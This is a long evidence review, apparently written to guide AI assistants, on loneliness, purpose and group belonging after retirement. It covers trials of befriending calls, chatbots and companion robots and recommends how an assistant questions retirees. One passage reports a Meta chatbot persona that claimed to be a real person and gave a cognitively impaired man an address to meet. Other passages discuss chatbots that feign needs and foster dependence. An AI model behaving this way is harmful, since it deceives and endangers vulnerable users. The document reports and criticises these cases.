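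In *Gender Differences in the Mechanism of Involuntary Retirement on Loneliness*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied why involuntary retirement is linked to loneliness among 2,087 American retirees aged 65 and over. Among men, the two were linked through poor physical health and low confidence in their own abilities. Women had those problems too, often along with money trouble and a lack of support, but for them involuntary retirement was also linked to loneliness directly. All the data came from one year, so they can't show which came first. Some of these men may have lost both their jobs and their friends because of poor health.

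### How the results fit together

The studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because they counted loneliness differently. Kenny and colleagues only counted people who scored 6 or more, so a retiree who went from 5 to 4 would not have affected their result, whereas the European average would have included that one-point drop. The English study was also too small to rule out modest effects. About a fifth of people were lonely to begin with, and the margin of error allows for a rate of roughly 16% to 23% among the newly retired.

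The method matters even more. When Guthmuller and colleagues compared each person with their own past, without using pension ages, they found no effect of retirement on loneliness, either soon afterwards or later. They found a fall in loneliness only when they looked at retirements caused by reaching pension age. The first comparison also includes people who retired because they were ill or a spouse was dying, and their troubles could cancel out the benefit to everyone else.

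So a plausible reading is that retirement at the usual age is mildly good for most people's social lives once they have settled in, while leaving work involuntarily is associated with more loneliness. A study's average would then depend on how many people from each group it includes. This could also help explain the American figures, since nearly half of American retirees leave work earlier than they had planned. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because families, pensions and working lives differ a good deal between China and the United States. No study has measured all of these things together.

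### What human help achieves

An assistant that finds someone lonely will often want to point them towards other people, so it should know how much that tends to help. The Hong Kong trial is one of the largest and longest tests. Tang and colleagues recruited 1,151 people aged 65 and over who were lonely, poor and living alone, with no internet at home. Their average age was 77, older than most new retirees. Volunteers aged 50 to 70, with 12 hours of training, phoned each of them for half an hour twice a week for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of call.

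| Kind of call | What the volunteer did | People | Dropped out by 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | Helped the person choose, plan and keep up activities that mattered to them | 335 | 59% |
| Mindfulness | Taught attention to the present moment and acceptance of feelings | 460 | 70% |
| Befriending | Chatted about the news, holidays or whatever interested the person | 356 | 50% |

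After 12 months, the behavioural activation and mindfulness groups were each, on average, about 0.7 points (0.11 standard deviations) less lonely than the befriending group on the long version of the loneliness scale, which runs from 20 to 80. That is about a quarter of the 2.86 points that the researchers had decided in advance a person would need to improve by for the change to matter. On a second loneliness questionnaire, only behavioural activation did better than befriending, again by very little.

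Even this small advantage is doubtful, because 61% of participants had dropped out. When Tang and colleagues looked only at people who followed the programme as planned, neither kind of call did significantly better than befriending.

Loneliness fell somewhat in all three groups in the Hong Kong trial, and friendly conversation may have been part of the reason. The review *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* describes another programme in which calls from trained volunteers, who mainly listened with empathy, reduced loneliness and depression over a short period. But everyone in the Hong Kong trial received calls of some kind, and the city lifted its pandemic restrictions during the trial, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the calls. Trials of chatbots and robots should be checked for the same problems.

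The review also describes a programme called I-SOCIAL, which began by working out what was keeping each person from company. It then combined counselling and group activities with suggestions for things to do nearby. Participants were less lonely than a comparison group when the programme ended and three months later. Nobody can say which part was responsible, but an assistant could copy the first step.

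### What an assistant should ask first

The assistant should start by asking whether someone has as much company as they want, for example "Do you see as much of people as you'd like?" If Ruth says yes, the assistant should drop the subject. It should ask only if it has a reason to, such as Anna remarking that the weekdays are long, and not just because someone mentions being retired.

If the answer is no, the assistant should find out what is missing. It could ask Anna whether she misses having someone to talk to at home or being part of a team. If she misses her husband's company, it could ask when he plans to retire and whether he could cut his hours before then. If she misses the team, it can help her look for another one. It is also worth asking when the loneliness began, since it may ease by itself if it started with retirement but probably won't if it has lasted for ten years.

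Tom may need a less direct approach. ONS notes that some people, especially older men, may be reluctant to admit to loneliness, and advises asking the three indirect questions before any that mentions it. Pereira (2026), in *I Am Not Lonely; I Am Just No Longer Needed*, interviewed 32 men aged 60 to 83 in Lisbon several times over a few months. Many of them wanted more than to see people; they wanted others to expect them, consult them and rely on them. If Tom says that nobody needs him any more, the assistant could ask who used to rely on him and for what. It should not insist that he is lonely, because he may be describing only the loss of his job.

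The assistant should ask not only what keeps Tom at home but also how his mood has been and whether he still enjoys the things he usually does. If he has felt low or lost interest most days for a couple of weeks, the assistant should suggest that he see a doctor, whatever he has said about company. If he mentions suicide, the assistant should direct him to a crisis line or emergency help immediately and leave the other questions for later.

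## Whether talking to an AI relieves loneliness

Talking to an AI can lift someone's mood for a while, but controlled trials have not shown that it makes people less lonely over the following weeks or months. Researchers know even less about whether time spent talking to an AI adds to time spent with other people or replaces it. None of the trials set out to study people who had just retired.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

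Suppose Tom chats with an assistant most evenings. "It helps with his loneliness" could mean any of these:

- He feels better when he puts the phone down than he did when he picked it up. To test this, researchers only have to ask about his mood before and after.
- He is less lonely after three months. Researchers would need to give him a loneliness questionnaire at the start and at the end, and compare him with similar people who did not chat.
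- He sees at least as much of other people as he did before. Researchers would need to count his visits and phone calls, which a loneliness questionnaire doesn't do.

Any of these can be true without the others. Tom could enjoy every conversation and still be as lonely in spring as he was in autumn. He could also become less lonely and, as a result, stop ringing the men he used to work with.

### Trials with students and other adults

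A University of British Columbia trial tested both mood and loneliness, and the results for the two differed. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, sympathise and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a diary.

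Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. At the end of the two weeks, though, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and chatting with Sam had reduced loneliness no more than writing in the diary. A lack of warmth doesn't explain this, since Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that the students needed to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, and there are other possible explanations, such as that a fellow student, unlike Sam, might become a friend.

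Because it included a diary group, this study is better evidence for ordinary human contact than the Hong Kong telephone trial, in which everyone received calls. It is weaker evidence about older people because its participants were students. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, pointed out that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might do more for someone isolated.

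*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no overall benefit. The researchers asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika made no detectable difference to loneliness, satisfaction with social life or relationships. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, though it would probably have detected a large one.

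People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their dealings with family and friends more. Guingrich and Graziano's measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so this doesn't show whether Replika helped or harmed these people. It does suggest that Replika could affect the people who most want company even if its average effect is zero.

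The largest trial cannot show whether chatbots reduce loneliness, because everyone in it used one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 adults who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The research team, which included OpenAI staff, randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly, but Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

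### Human contact and emotional dependence

Fang and colleagues also measured emotional dependence, which they define as distress when separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. This is different from losing a skill by leaving a task to a machine. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started on these measures.

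Participants chose how long to chat, however, so this is only a correlation. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might well have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. "Heavy use" is also relative, since the average was about five minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged 28. Most people showed little dependence, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

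*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study that found the opposite correlation. Among 291 older people who lived alone with a smart speaker, frequent use was associated with reduced loneliness two months later. Older people may respond differently, or frequent use may reflect trouble in one group and energy in another. Researchers would have to assign people to longer or shorter use to find out.

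Impersonal conversations deserve concern too. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal topics became very slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. If that result holds up, Anna could come to feel she needs an assistant that she uses only for recipes and history. But chatbots may be less habit-forming than people fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

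A longer study suggests that using chatbots may reduce the time people spend with others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, treated them more as company or confided in them more also spent less time with other people in person. Those who spent less time with other people reported lower well-being.

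These links are weak. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. The resulting difference in well-being was only about 0.02 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use reduced the time people spent with others or people who already had little company turned to chatbots.

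Only 37% of the original participants took the second survey, mostly because about 60% had left Prolific, the website through which Zhang and colleagues had recruited them. More than nine in ten of those still on Prolific took part again. But heavy users and people with high well-being were less likely to return, so the second survey mainly describes lighter and less happy users.

That loss could even have created the link between use and well-being. Suppose there are 100 heavy users and 100 light users, and half of each are happy, so use and happiness are unrelated. If only 10 of the happy heavy users return, compared with 20 people from each of the other three groups, then a third of the returning heavy users are happy, compared with half of the returning light users, and chatbots look harmful. The loss would not distort the link this way if being happy and being a heavy user each made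 people less likely to return, but the combination had no extra effect. Zhang and colleagues statistically corrected for who came back, but the correction can't account for things they didn't measure.

The study is therefore a reason for an assistant to notice when someone is withdrawing from other people, though it doesn't establish that the assistant would be the cause.

### Trials with older people

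The most encouraging trial with older people tested a robot that spoke words written by people. Murayama and Takase, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. About half of them kept a small talking robot at home for four weeks. When they spoke to it, it passed the message to a trained operator, who wrote a reply for the robot to read aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it, and it gave reminders about meals and medicines. The rest received nothing until the trial ended.

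On the loneliness scale, which runs from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points among people with the robot and by 0.6 among those without it. The difference of 3.1 points is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 5.9. It is just above the 2.86 points that the Hong Kong researchers considered large enough to matter, but less than half the 7 points that Murayama and Takase had planned their trial around. The robot did not change how often people saw or phoned friends and relatives.

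Murayama and Takase expect the result to apply to robots that run on AI, because users of those describe similar experiences. This seems optimistic. Some participants said the conversations felt authentic because a person had written the replies, and the Canadian students also benefited only when a person was at the other end. Participants may also have given polite answers, because SECOM, which provides the service, paid for the trial, and its staff handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robots.

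Few trials have tested machines that produce their own replies, and their results are inconsistent. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) found only three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with 201 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the results varied so much that the plausible range runs from a very large fall to a large rise. One of the three appears to be a 12-week study, also described in the scoping review, in which both groups used a voice assistant. A trial like this can compare two versions of an assistant but can't show whether having one is better than having none.

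Gou and colleagues found a small reduction in symptoms of depression (0.25 standard deviations) across seven trials. Some of those trials used robots or computers for mental exercises, so the result is weak evidence for AI as company.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result, that loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations across ten studies. But the review compared users only with their own earlier scores, because too few studies had a usable comparison group. People often join a study when they feel especially lonely, and many would have improved anyway. Even the people in Tokyo who received no robot improved slightly. Half the groups in the review had 18 users or fewer, and none of the studies measured social isolation with a validated scale.

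Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues collected used a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. The others tested older voice assistants, scripted chatbots and robots, many of which were poor at conversation. Today's assistants are much better at conversation and may relieve loneliness more, but Sam, which was also built on generative AI, did not relieve it more.

Meier, Buchtova and colleagues, in *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, combined seven randomised trials of technologies ranging from online support groups to a therapy chatbot. The 580 participants were aged 14 to 100, and only three of the seven samples consisted of older people. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but the plausible range included no effect and a slight increase. In one trial, 17 people in residential care who had a companion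 robot became about 4 points less lonely, while 17 others became about 2 points lonelier. The robot, a mechanical seal called Paro, cannot talk, so conversation may not be the only thing that helps.

A Korean trial may soon provide better evidence. Its registration, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (ISRCTN, 2025), describes a 12-week study that enrolled 400 people, possibly including some care workers. Older people on lower incomes receive either usual care alone or usual care plus two AI phone calls a week. Usual care already includes home visits and calls from staff, so the trial will test AI as a supplement to human contact, not a replacement for it. The researchers plan to publish by March 2027.

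MIT Media Lab's *Investigating how usage of chatbots for social and emotional purposes affects loneliness* describes a one-month study of 225 people aged 65 and over, designed partly to learn whether chatbots complement human relationships or compete with them. It reports no results yet. These two studies will not show long-term effects, and Berlinger (2026) notes that no datasets yet follow older people's use of AI tools over time.

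### New York's figures for ElliQ

Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a talking robot for older people that, unlike most voice assistants, starts conversations itself. New York State's Office for the Aging gives it to isolated residents, and in August 2023 the office and the company announced the results in *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023). *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026) still reported a 95% reduction in February 2026.

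*The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023) describes a survey that its publisher, Intuition Robotics, sent to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. Of the 173 who completed it, 95.9% reported that ElliQ had reduced their loneliness at least a little. That figure is the share of users who reported a reduction, as the state agency's acting director told Fortune (2023), and does not mean that loneliness fell by 95%. If all 173 had gone from 7 to 6 on the three-question loneliness scale, the figure would have been 100%, but all of them would still have counted as lonely.

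The survey relied on people's own judgments of what ElliQ had done for them, and some may have rated it generously because it was free. It also excluded anyone who gave up in the first month. If none of the 105 people who didn't respond felt any less lonely, the share who benefited would be about 60%. That would still be a respectable result, but there was no control group, so nobody can say how many would have felt better without ElliQ.

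Two descriptions of the research make it sound more rigorous than it was. Andruszkiewicz mentions a "randomized group of users", and Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, "randomized controls". Surveying a random group of users is different from choosing at random who receives a robot. Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist who studied the device, told Demaitre that a randomised trial would be the next step. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) published the research in an academic journal as *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*. Three of the eight authors worked for Intuition Robotics.

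According to Demaitre, 56% of users also reported more connection with other people. This is the most interesting ElliQ result for someone like Tom, because it suggests that a machine might bring people into contact, but the result has the same weaknesses. Kang, Kim and Pelish, in *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People*, interviewed nine people who had received one. The interviewees described it as helpful for loneliness, but two had sent it back, partly over privacy worries. Many people evidently like ElliQ, but New York has not shown whether it reduces loneliness, or by how much.

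### Where recent retirees fall in the evidence

The studies concentrate on people much younger or much older than the typical new retiree.

| Study | Average age | Loneliness | Contact with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC Psychology | First-year students | No better than a diary | Not reported |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 34 | No clear effect | No clear effect on relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | 40 | Fell slightly, with no chatbot-free group | Fell slightly, with no chatbot-free group |
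| Zhang and colleagues | 29 at follow-up | Not the main measure | Lower among heavier users |
| Murayama and Takase | 82 | Fell, but people wrote the replies | No change |
| Gou and colleagues | Mid-70s to mid-80s | No clear effect | Not pooled |

Some recent retirees probably took part in these studies. If the ages in Fang and colleagues' trial followed a bell curve, about 15 of the 981 participants were 65 or over. Zhang and colleagues' oldest returning participant was 66. These groups are too small to analyse separately, and none of the researchers reported results for people who had just stopped work. The Korean and MIT studies may include more recent retirees, but both selected participants by age, not by retirement date.

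Anna, Tom and Ruth are in their sixties, so any advice to them has to rely on studies of other age groups. The students' results may apply to Anna more than their age suggests because, like her, they had just lost their old routine and were starting again among strangers. Tom has more in common with the people in Tokyo because he lives alone, but he is 20 years younger than most of them, and 94% of them were women.

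### The case for AI company

A person may be better company than a chatbot, but people aren't always available. The Hong Kong programme required about 4,600 hours of volunteers' time to give 1,151 people a month of calls. An assistant could make the same calls at any hour and at very little cost. Julie, in AARP's diary study, talks to an app in the small hours, when her realistic alternative is lying awake.

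AI calls may also reach people who would never install a chatbot. *Who is left behind?* (Choi, Khor and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI check-in calls in rural South Korea, concluded that the calls may suit older people who live alone, have more symptoms of depression and have little access to digital services. Some people never engaged with the calls, and the researchers do not yet know why.

Some people may prefer talking to a machine, particularly about things they find embarrassing. Tom might admit to an assistant at midnight that he hasn't spoken to anyone since Sunday, but not to a volunteer or his doctor. He also owes the assistant nothing, so he needn't worry about ringing too often. In AARP's survey, emotional support from AI appealed to fewer people than practical help, but still to more than a third.

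Some retirees seem to do well with a device. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old retired administrative assistant who has exercised more and met new people since she installed an ElliQ robot. One story can't show that the robot caused these changes, but it shows that a person can gain company from an AI and from other people at the same time.

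A pleasant half-hour with an assistant also has some value even if it leaves loneliness unchanged. People recommend radio programmes without expecting them to cure loneliness. The objection is that a chatbot might replace something better, and that depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Tom has probably lost nothing if he talks to an assistant instead of watching television, but if he does it instead of meeting a friend, both of them have lost an evening's company.

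### AI that passes for a person

Making chatbots more humanlike may put older people off, although designers often do it in the hope that people will find them better company. In a Singapore study of 140 older people, those who found a chatbot more humanlike were less willing to use it. The study compared people by their impressions, so it doesn't prove that the humanlike manner put them off, but it does weaken the assumption that people always prefer a more humanlike chatbot.

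The danger is greatest when someone believes the chatbot is a person. In 2025 Reuters reported the death of a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who had been messaging a chatbot persona created by Meta. The persona told him it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He fell on the way there and died of his injuries. A single case can't show how common such confusion is, but it does show that the people most open to a chatbot's company may include some of those least able to tell that it isn't a person.

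An assistant can play along with a nickname or a joke without deceiving anyone. Mark, another participant in AARP's diary study, has named his assistant Buddy, and nothing suggests that he takes it for a person. But an assistant should never claim to be human, suggest meeting in person or give an address as its home. If someone asks whether it is real, or writes as though it were a person, it should say plainly that it is an AI. It may have to repeat this often to someone with memory problems, since one notice at the start of a conversation is easy to forget.

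Li's explanation for the Canadian result was that people need to give as well as receive. If a chatbot pretended to have troubles of its own, Tom could comfort it and feel useful, but the chatbot would be lying to him and he would be kind to it for false reasons. The pretence might make the chatbot feel like better company, but it might also make it harder to leave. Fang and colleagues cite research in which people who became emotionally dependent on Replika often believed that it had needs they had to meet. If Tom wants to be needed, the assistant should help him find people who could use his help.

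### When a retiree wants company from an assistant

If Tom wants to talk about baseball at midnight, the assistant should join in. Telling him to call a friend would be useless at that hour and might feel like a rejection. The assistant shouldn't promise that chatting will make him less lonely, because the evidence doesn't support that. If he mentions a former workmate, it could ask whether they are still in touch and offer to help him write a message the next day.

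Students in the Canadian trial became less lonely by texting a stranger who was going through the same change, and Anna might benefit similarly from texting another newly retired nurse. An assistant could help her find a group for retired nurses and suggest exchanging daily messages with one of the members. No one has tested this with retirees, so the assistant should also ask her after a few weeks whether she is enjoying it.

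The assistant should pay attention if someone starts cancelling plans in order to chat, gets upset when the service is unavailable or says that nobody else understands them. Time spent chatting is a poor warning sign on its own, because it could reflect either distress or enthusiasm. A direct question is better, such as "Are you seeing people more or less often than you were a few months ago?" If the answer is "less" and the person minds, the assistant should help them see more of other people before it offers more of its own company. It also shouldn't coax people to stay when they say goodbye.

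Ruth hasn't asked for company and doesn't need it. Fortune reports that New York users of the robot ElliQ have about 34 exchanges with it a day, and that it starts many of them. That might comfort someone who would otherwise hear no voice all day, but Ruth likes her quiet afternoons, and an assistant should not interrupt them.

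## Purpose, being needed and belonging to groups

Besides company, a job gives people aims and makes others depend on them, and a pleasant chat doesn't replace either. Retired Americans report less purpose in life than working Americans, but retirement seems to increase the sense of purpose of people who stop working because they have reached pension age. Belonging to several groups may help retirees who feel aimless or unneeded, though most of the evidence is correlational.

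### Purpose, meaning, mattering and generativity

People who say they have lost their purpose can mean several things. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson coined the term "generativity" and thought guiding the next generation was the main task of middle adulthood.

| Notion | What it is | What someone who lacks it might say |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in life | Having aims that matter to oneself and give direction to one's days | "I don't know what to do with myself." |
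| Meaning | A broader sense that one's life makes sense and is worthwhile | "I can't see what it was all for." |
| Mattering | The sense of being noticed, valued and needed by others | "If I stopped turning up, nobody would ring." |
| Generativity | Care for those who come after, through children, teaching or work that will last | "I never passed on what I know." |

A person can have one of these without the others. Suppose Anna, who retired after forty years of caring for patients, is learning Italian, swims a mile every Tuesday and plans to walk across northern Spain. She has plenty of purpose, but nobody depends on her as her patients did. An assistant that saw only her calendar would conclude that she was thriving. If she complained of feeling useless, it might suggest a pottery class, which would give her another activity but wouldn't make anyone need her.

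A grandmother who minds three small children four days a week has the opposite problem. She matters a great deal to her family but may have no time for any aim of her own. A man who writes down the history of his town for whoever lives there in fifty years is being generative, although nobody is waiting to read it now. Somebody with a strong faith or a happy marriage may find life meaningful without working towards a particular goal.

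Many of the older men Pereira interviewed in Lisbon wanted to matter to other people, to be consulted and relied on, and more hobbies would not have given them that. When someone says they feel useless or lost, an assistant could ask whether they have too little they want to do or too few people who need them to do it. If Anna says that nobody needs her, she might get more from training hospice volunteers, where she would also pass on what she knows, than from learning Italian.

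### What retirement does to purpose

In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) found that the effect of retirement on purpose depended on whom they compared. They used data from 8,113 people in the Health and Retirement Study, who answered seven questions about purpose up to three times, four years apart. Since a job supplies goals, one would expect people to have less purpose without it, and older surveys seemed to confirm this. Yemiscigil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 2,858 people in which retirees reported less purpose than others.

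| Comparison | Difference in purpose, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Retirees with workers, at one time, allowing for age | −0.21 |
| Each person with their own past | −0.08 |
| People who retired because they had reached a pension age | +0.32 |

The last figure is an instrumental-variable estimate, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.57. It is equivalent to a person raising two of their seven answers by one step on a six-step scale.

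Ruth's case shows how comparing retirees with people who still work can make a gain in purpose look like a loss. Suppose she scored 4.2 out of 6 for purpose while she was cleaning and scores 4.5 now. A teacher her age who still works because she loves her job scores 5. Comparing the two women suggests that retirement lowered Ruth's score by half a point, when her score has risen by 0.3. People who find their work purposeful tend to stay in it, so those still working at 68 are an unusual group.

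Comparing Ruth with her own past fixes that problem, but a bereavement in the same year could still make retirement look harmful. The pension-age estimate avoids both problems. In this study, reaching 62, when Americans can first claim a reduced Social Security pension, raised the chance of having retired by 17 percentage points. Reaching the age for a full pension (65 to 67, depending on year of birth) raised it by another 10 points.

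Americans also become eligible for Medicare at 65, so some of the gain could be relief at having secure health insurance. But Medicare is unlikely to explain all of it, because the results based on the two pension ages were consistent with each other, and turning 62 doesn't make people eligible for Medicare.

Yemiscigil and colleagues attribute the gain to poorer people leaving jobs they disliked. Compared with the whole sample, people who retired because they had reached 62 were 44% less likely to have been highly satisfied with their jobs and 48% less likely to have earned more than the median. If half of the whole sample earned more than the median, only about a quarter of this group did. Ruth sounds a good deal like the people in this group. The explanation is plausible but not proven, because these figures describe who retired at 62, and the researchers estimated one average gain rather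 than separate gains for richer and poorer people.

People who retired on reaching full pension age resembled the rest of the sample, except that more of them were women. Anna might therefore gain purpose, lose it or notice no change. The gain was clearer in the first four years of retirement (0.37 standard deviations) than in the next four (0.20, with a range that includes zero). This could be because Atchley's honeymoon phase was wearing off, or just because the survey had followed fewer people for that long.

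These figures don't cover people in Tom's situation, because the researchers left out anyone who was unemployed, disabled or out of the labour force at any of the surveys. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) comes closer. It surveyed 558 people in Hawaii, with an average age of 60, and found that people who had retired because of poor health, pressure or dismissal reported less purpose than those who had retired for other reasons. Fully retired people also reported less purpose than people who were still working or partly retired. Because the study surveyed people only once, it can't show whether losing a job lowered anyone's purpose, but it does suggest that an assistant should not reassure Tom with the good news about pension ages.

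Ruth needs no reassurance. An assistant that offered to help her "find new purpose" would be assuming that her old job gave her one, and she might reasonably doubt that cleaning other people's floors did.

### Keeping busy, and doing without a purpose

Retirees are often advised to keep busy. In the Hawaiian survey, more active people reported more purpose, whether they were working, partly retired or fully retired, and the link was strongest among the partly retired. But people with a cause to work for are likely to get out more, so the purpose may lead to the activity.

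In *Does being active mean being purposeful in older adulthood?*, Lewis and Hill separate the question of whether active people have more purpose than inactive people from whether a given person has more purpose when they are more active than usual. Anna might be more active and more purposeful than Tom only because she is healthier, in which case copying her timetable would do little for Tom. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell the two apart, as Lewis and Hill did with three rounds of the Health and Retirement Study. Even then, a third factor could explain the link, such as a bad winter that keeps someone indoors and also lowers their spirits.

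An assistant can help one person make a rough version of the same comparison. If Anna tries volunteering for a month, it could ask her afterwards whether those weeks felt different and which part she would miss if she stopped. Her answers would be poor evidence about retirees in general, but they would be more useful to her than the average result for a group.

Some retirees don't want a purpose. In *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful Retirement*, Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021) note earlier research in which some people thought a purpose was not essential once they had retired. In their own survey of 2,009 Americans aged 18 to 93, people on average rated having a purpose in retirement as important. Those who were older, more conscientious or less prone to worry gave it more importance. Whether people were still working made no apparent difference.

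Best and colleagues conclude that older people might welcome programmes that help them find a purpose. Many probably would, but some people may disagree with the average rating, and the average participant was 48 and only imagining retirement. After decades of targets and shifts that someone else set, a person may have been looking forward to having nothing to aim at.

If the subject comes up, an assistant could ask Ruth whether she would like to work towards anything or is happy as things are. If she says she has everything she wants, it should believe her. But somebody who says "What would be the point?" may be depressed rather than content, and the assistant should ask about their mood before it says anything about goals.

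### Why several groups may be better than one

When Anna says "I'm a nurse", she is describing both herself and a group she belongs to. Psychologists use the term social identity for the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to groups such as a profession, a family or a team. The social identity model of identity change is a theory of how life changes affect social identity. *GROUPS 4 RETIREMENT* (La Rue, Haslam and colleagues, 2023) sets it out roughly as follows.

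People get self-respect, a sense of control, purpose and practical support from groups they identify with. Retirement takes away or weakens the groups that came with the job. A person who belonged to several groups before retiring will probably keep some of them ("continuity" in the theory). They also find it easier to join new ones ("gain"), because their other groups give them practice at belonging and introduce them to new people. Groups help most when they are compatible with each other.

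Anna would lose her only group when she retired if she belonged just to her ward team. If she also sang in a choir and walked with a hiking club, she would still have two of her three groups, and someone in the choir might take her along to a community garden.

Tom's case shows compatibility most clearly. A club for retirees would be cheap and full of people with free weekdays, but it might make him feel worse, however friendly its members are. He is 62 and may still be applying for jobs, and joining would mean calling himself retired before he thinks he is.

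La Rue and colleagues cite a three-month study of recent American retirees that supports parts of the theory. People who belonged to more groups adjusted better, apparently because they joined new groups and came to identify with other retirees. Another study they cite, of retired academics, found that they had to loosen their attachment to academic life and preferred reviving old friendships to making new ones. Ronald, the retired head teacher, similarly avoided news of his old school. This complicates the advice to keep as many groups as possible, because people sometimes adjust by letting go of the group that mattered most to them.

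The theory also helps to explain why social participation correlates with good adjustment. A person can go to a lunch club with thirty other people without feeling part of the group. *Multiple Social Identities Enhance Health Post-Retirement Because They Are a Basis for Giving Social Support* links the benefits of groups to the help that members give, as well as the help they get. If so, a retiree would benefit more from being a choir's librarian than from sitting in its audience. Li offered a similar explanation for the trial in which Canadian students benefited from texting each other but not from chatting with a bot.

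One good objection to simply telling retirees to join more groups is that groups can do harm. In another paper on retirees' groups, La Rue (2023) points out that some groups have unwanted characteristics, such as stigma for their members. Peter, the retiree who needed a reason to stay out of the pub, would not have been better off joining a drinking circle.

The other objection is that most kinds of group may make little difference. Fancourt and Steptoe (2018), in *Community group membership and multidimensional subjective well-being in older age*, followed 2,548 English people aged 55 and over for ten years and looked at eight kinds of group. Only two were associated with better well-being later. People in education, arts or music classes had lower odds of frequent bad moods and were somewhat more satisfied with life, and people in religious groups had lower odds of bad moods. With eight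 kinds of group and several measures of well-being, one or two of these results could be due to chance.

A defender of the theory could fairly reply that Fancourt and Steptoe counted memberships, whereas the theory is about identification. Plenty of people belong to a gym without thinking of themselves as members of anything. But this reply makes the theory harder to test with large surveys, which rarely ask how much a group means to people. Because membership and identification differ, it is more useful for an assistant to ask someone which groups they would mind losing than which groups they are in.

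### Losing groups and the risk of death

Steffens and colleagues (2016), in *Social group memberships in retirement are associated with reduced risk of premature death*, followed 424 people in England for six years after they retired. Among those who had belonged to two groups before retiring, the risk of dying in that time was 2% if they kept both, 5% if they lost one and 12% if they lost both. For each group that people lost in the first year of retirement, their quality of life six years later was about 10% lower. The researchers compared the effect on mortality to that of physical exercise.

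These numbers don't prove that leaving a group shortens anyone's life, because illness could cause both the leaving and the death. Someone who develops heart failure in the year they retire may give up the choir and the golf club and die four years later, and they would have died even if they had stayed in both groups.

Steffens and colleagues controlled for age, gender, relationship status and social class. They also studied 424 people who were similar to the retirees in background and health at the start but did not retire, and found the pattern only among the retirees. That counts somewhat against the illness explanation, since illness should make working people drop out of groups too. But it isn't decisive, because people who fell ill after the study began would have been more likely to stop work and so end up among the retirees.

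The study also recorded few deaths, 28 among the 424 retirees, according to the news service HealthDay. If 40 people had gone from two groups to none, a 12% risk would mean about five deaths, and two more or fewer would change that estimate considerably. The researchers probably read the three percentages off a single curve fitted to everybody rather than counting deaths in three separate sets of retirees. The odds of dying rise by the same factor, about 2.6, at each step, as they would on such a curve.

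The study gives an assistant a reason to ask why when someone mentions dropping out of something. Tom may have quit his bowling team because of his back or the cost, or because he had been bored with bowling for years. The assistant should not warn him that quitting could kill him, because that would be frightening and may be false.

### A 45-minute programme for people about to retire

La Rue and colleagues turned the social identity model into an online programme called GROUPS 4 RETIREMENT. People work through it alone in a single session of about 45 minutes, which has five parts:

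1. They learn why belonging to groups is good for health in retirement.
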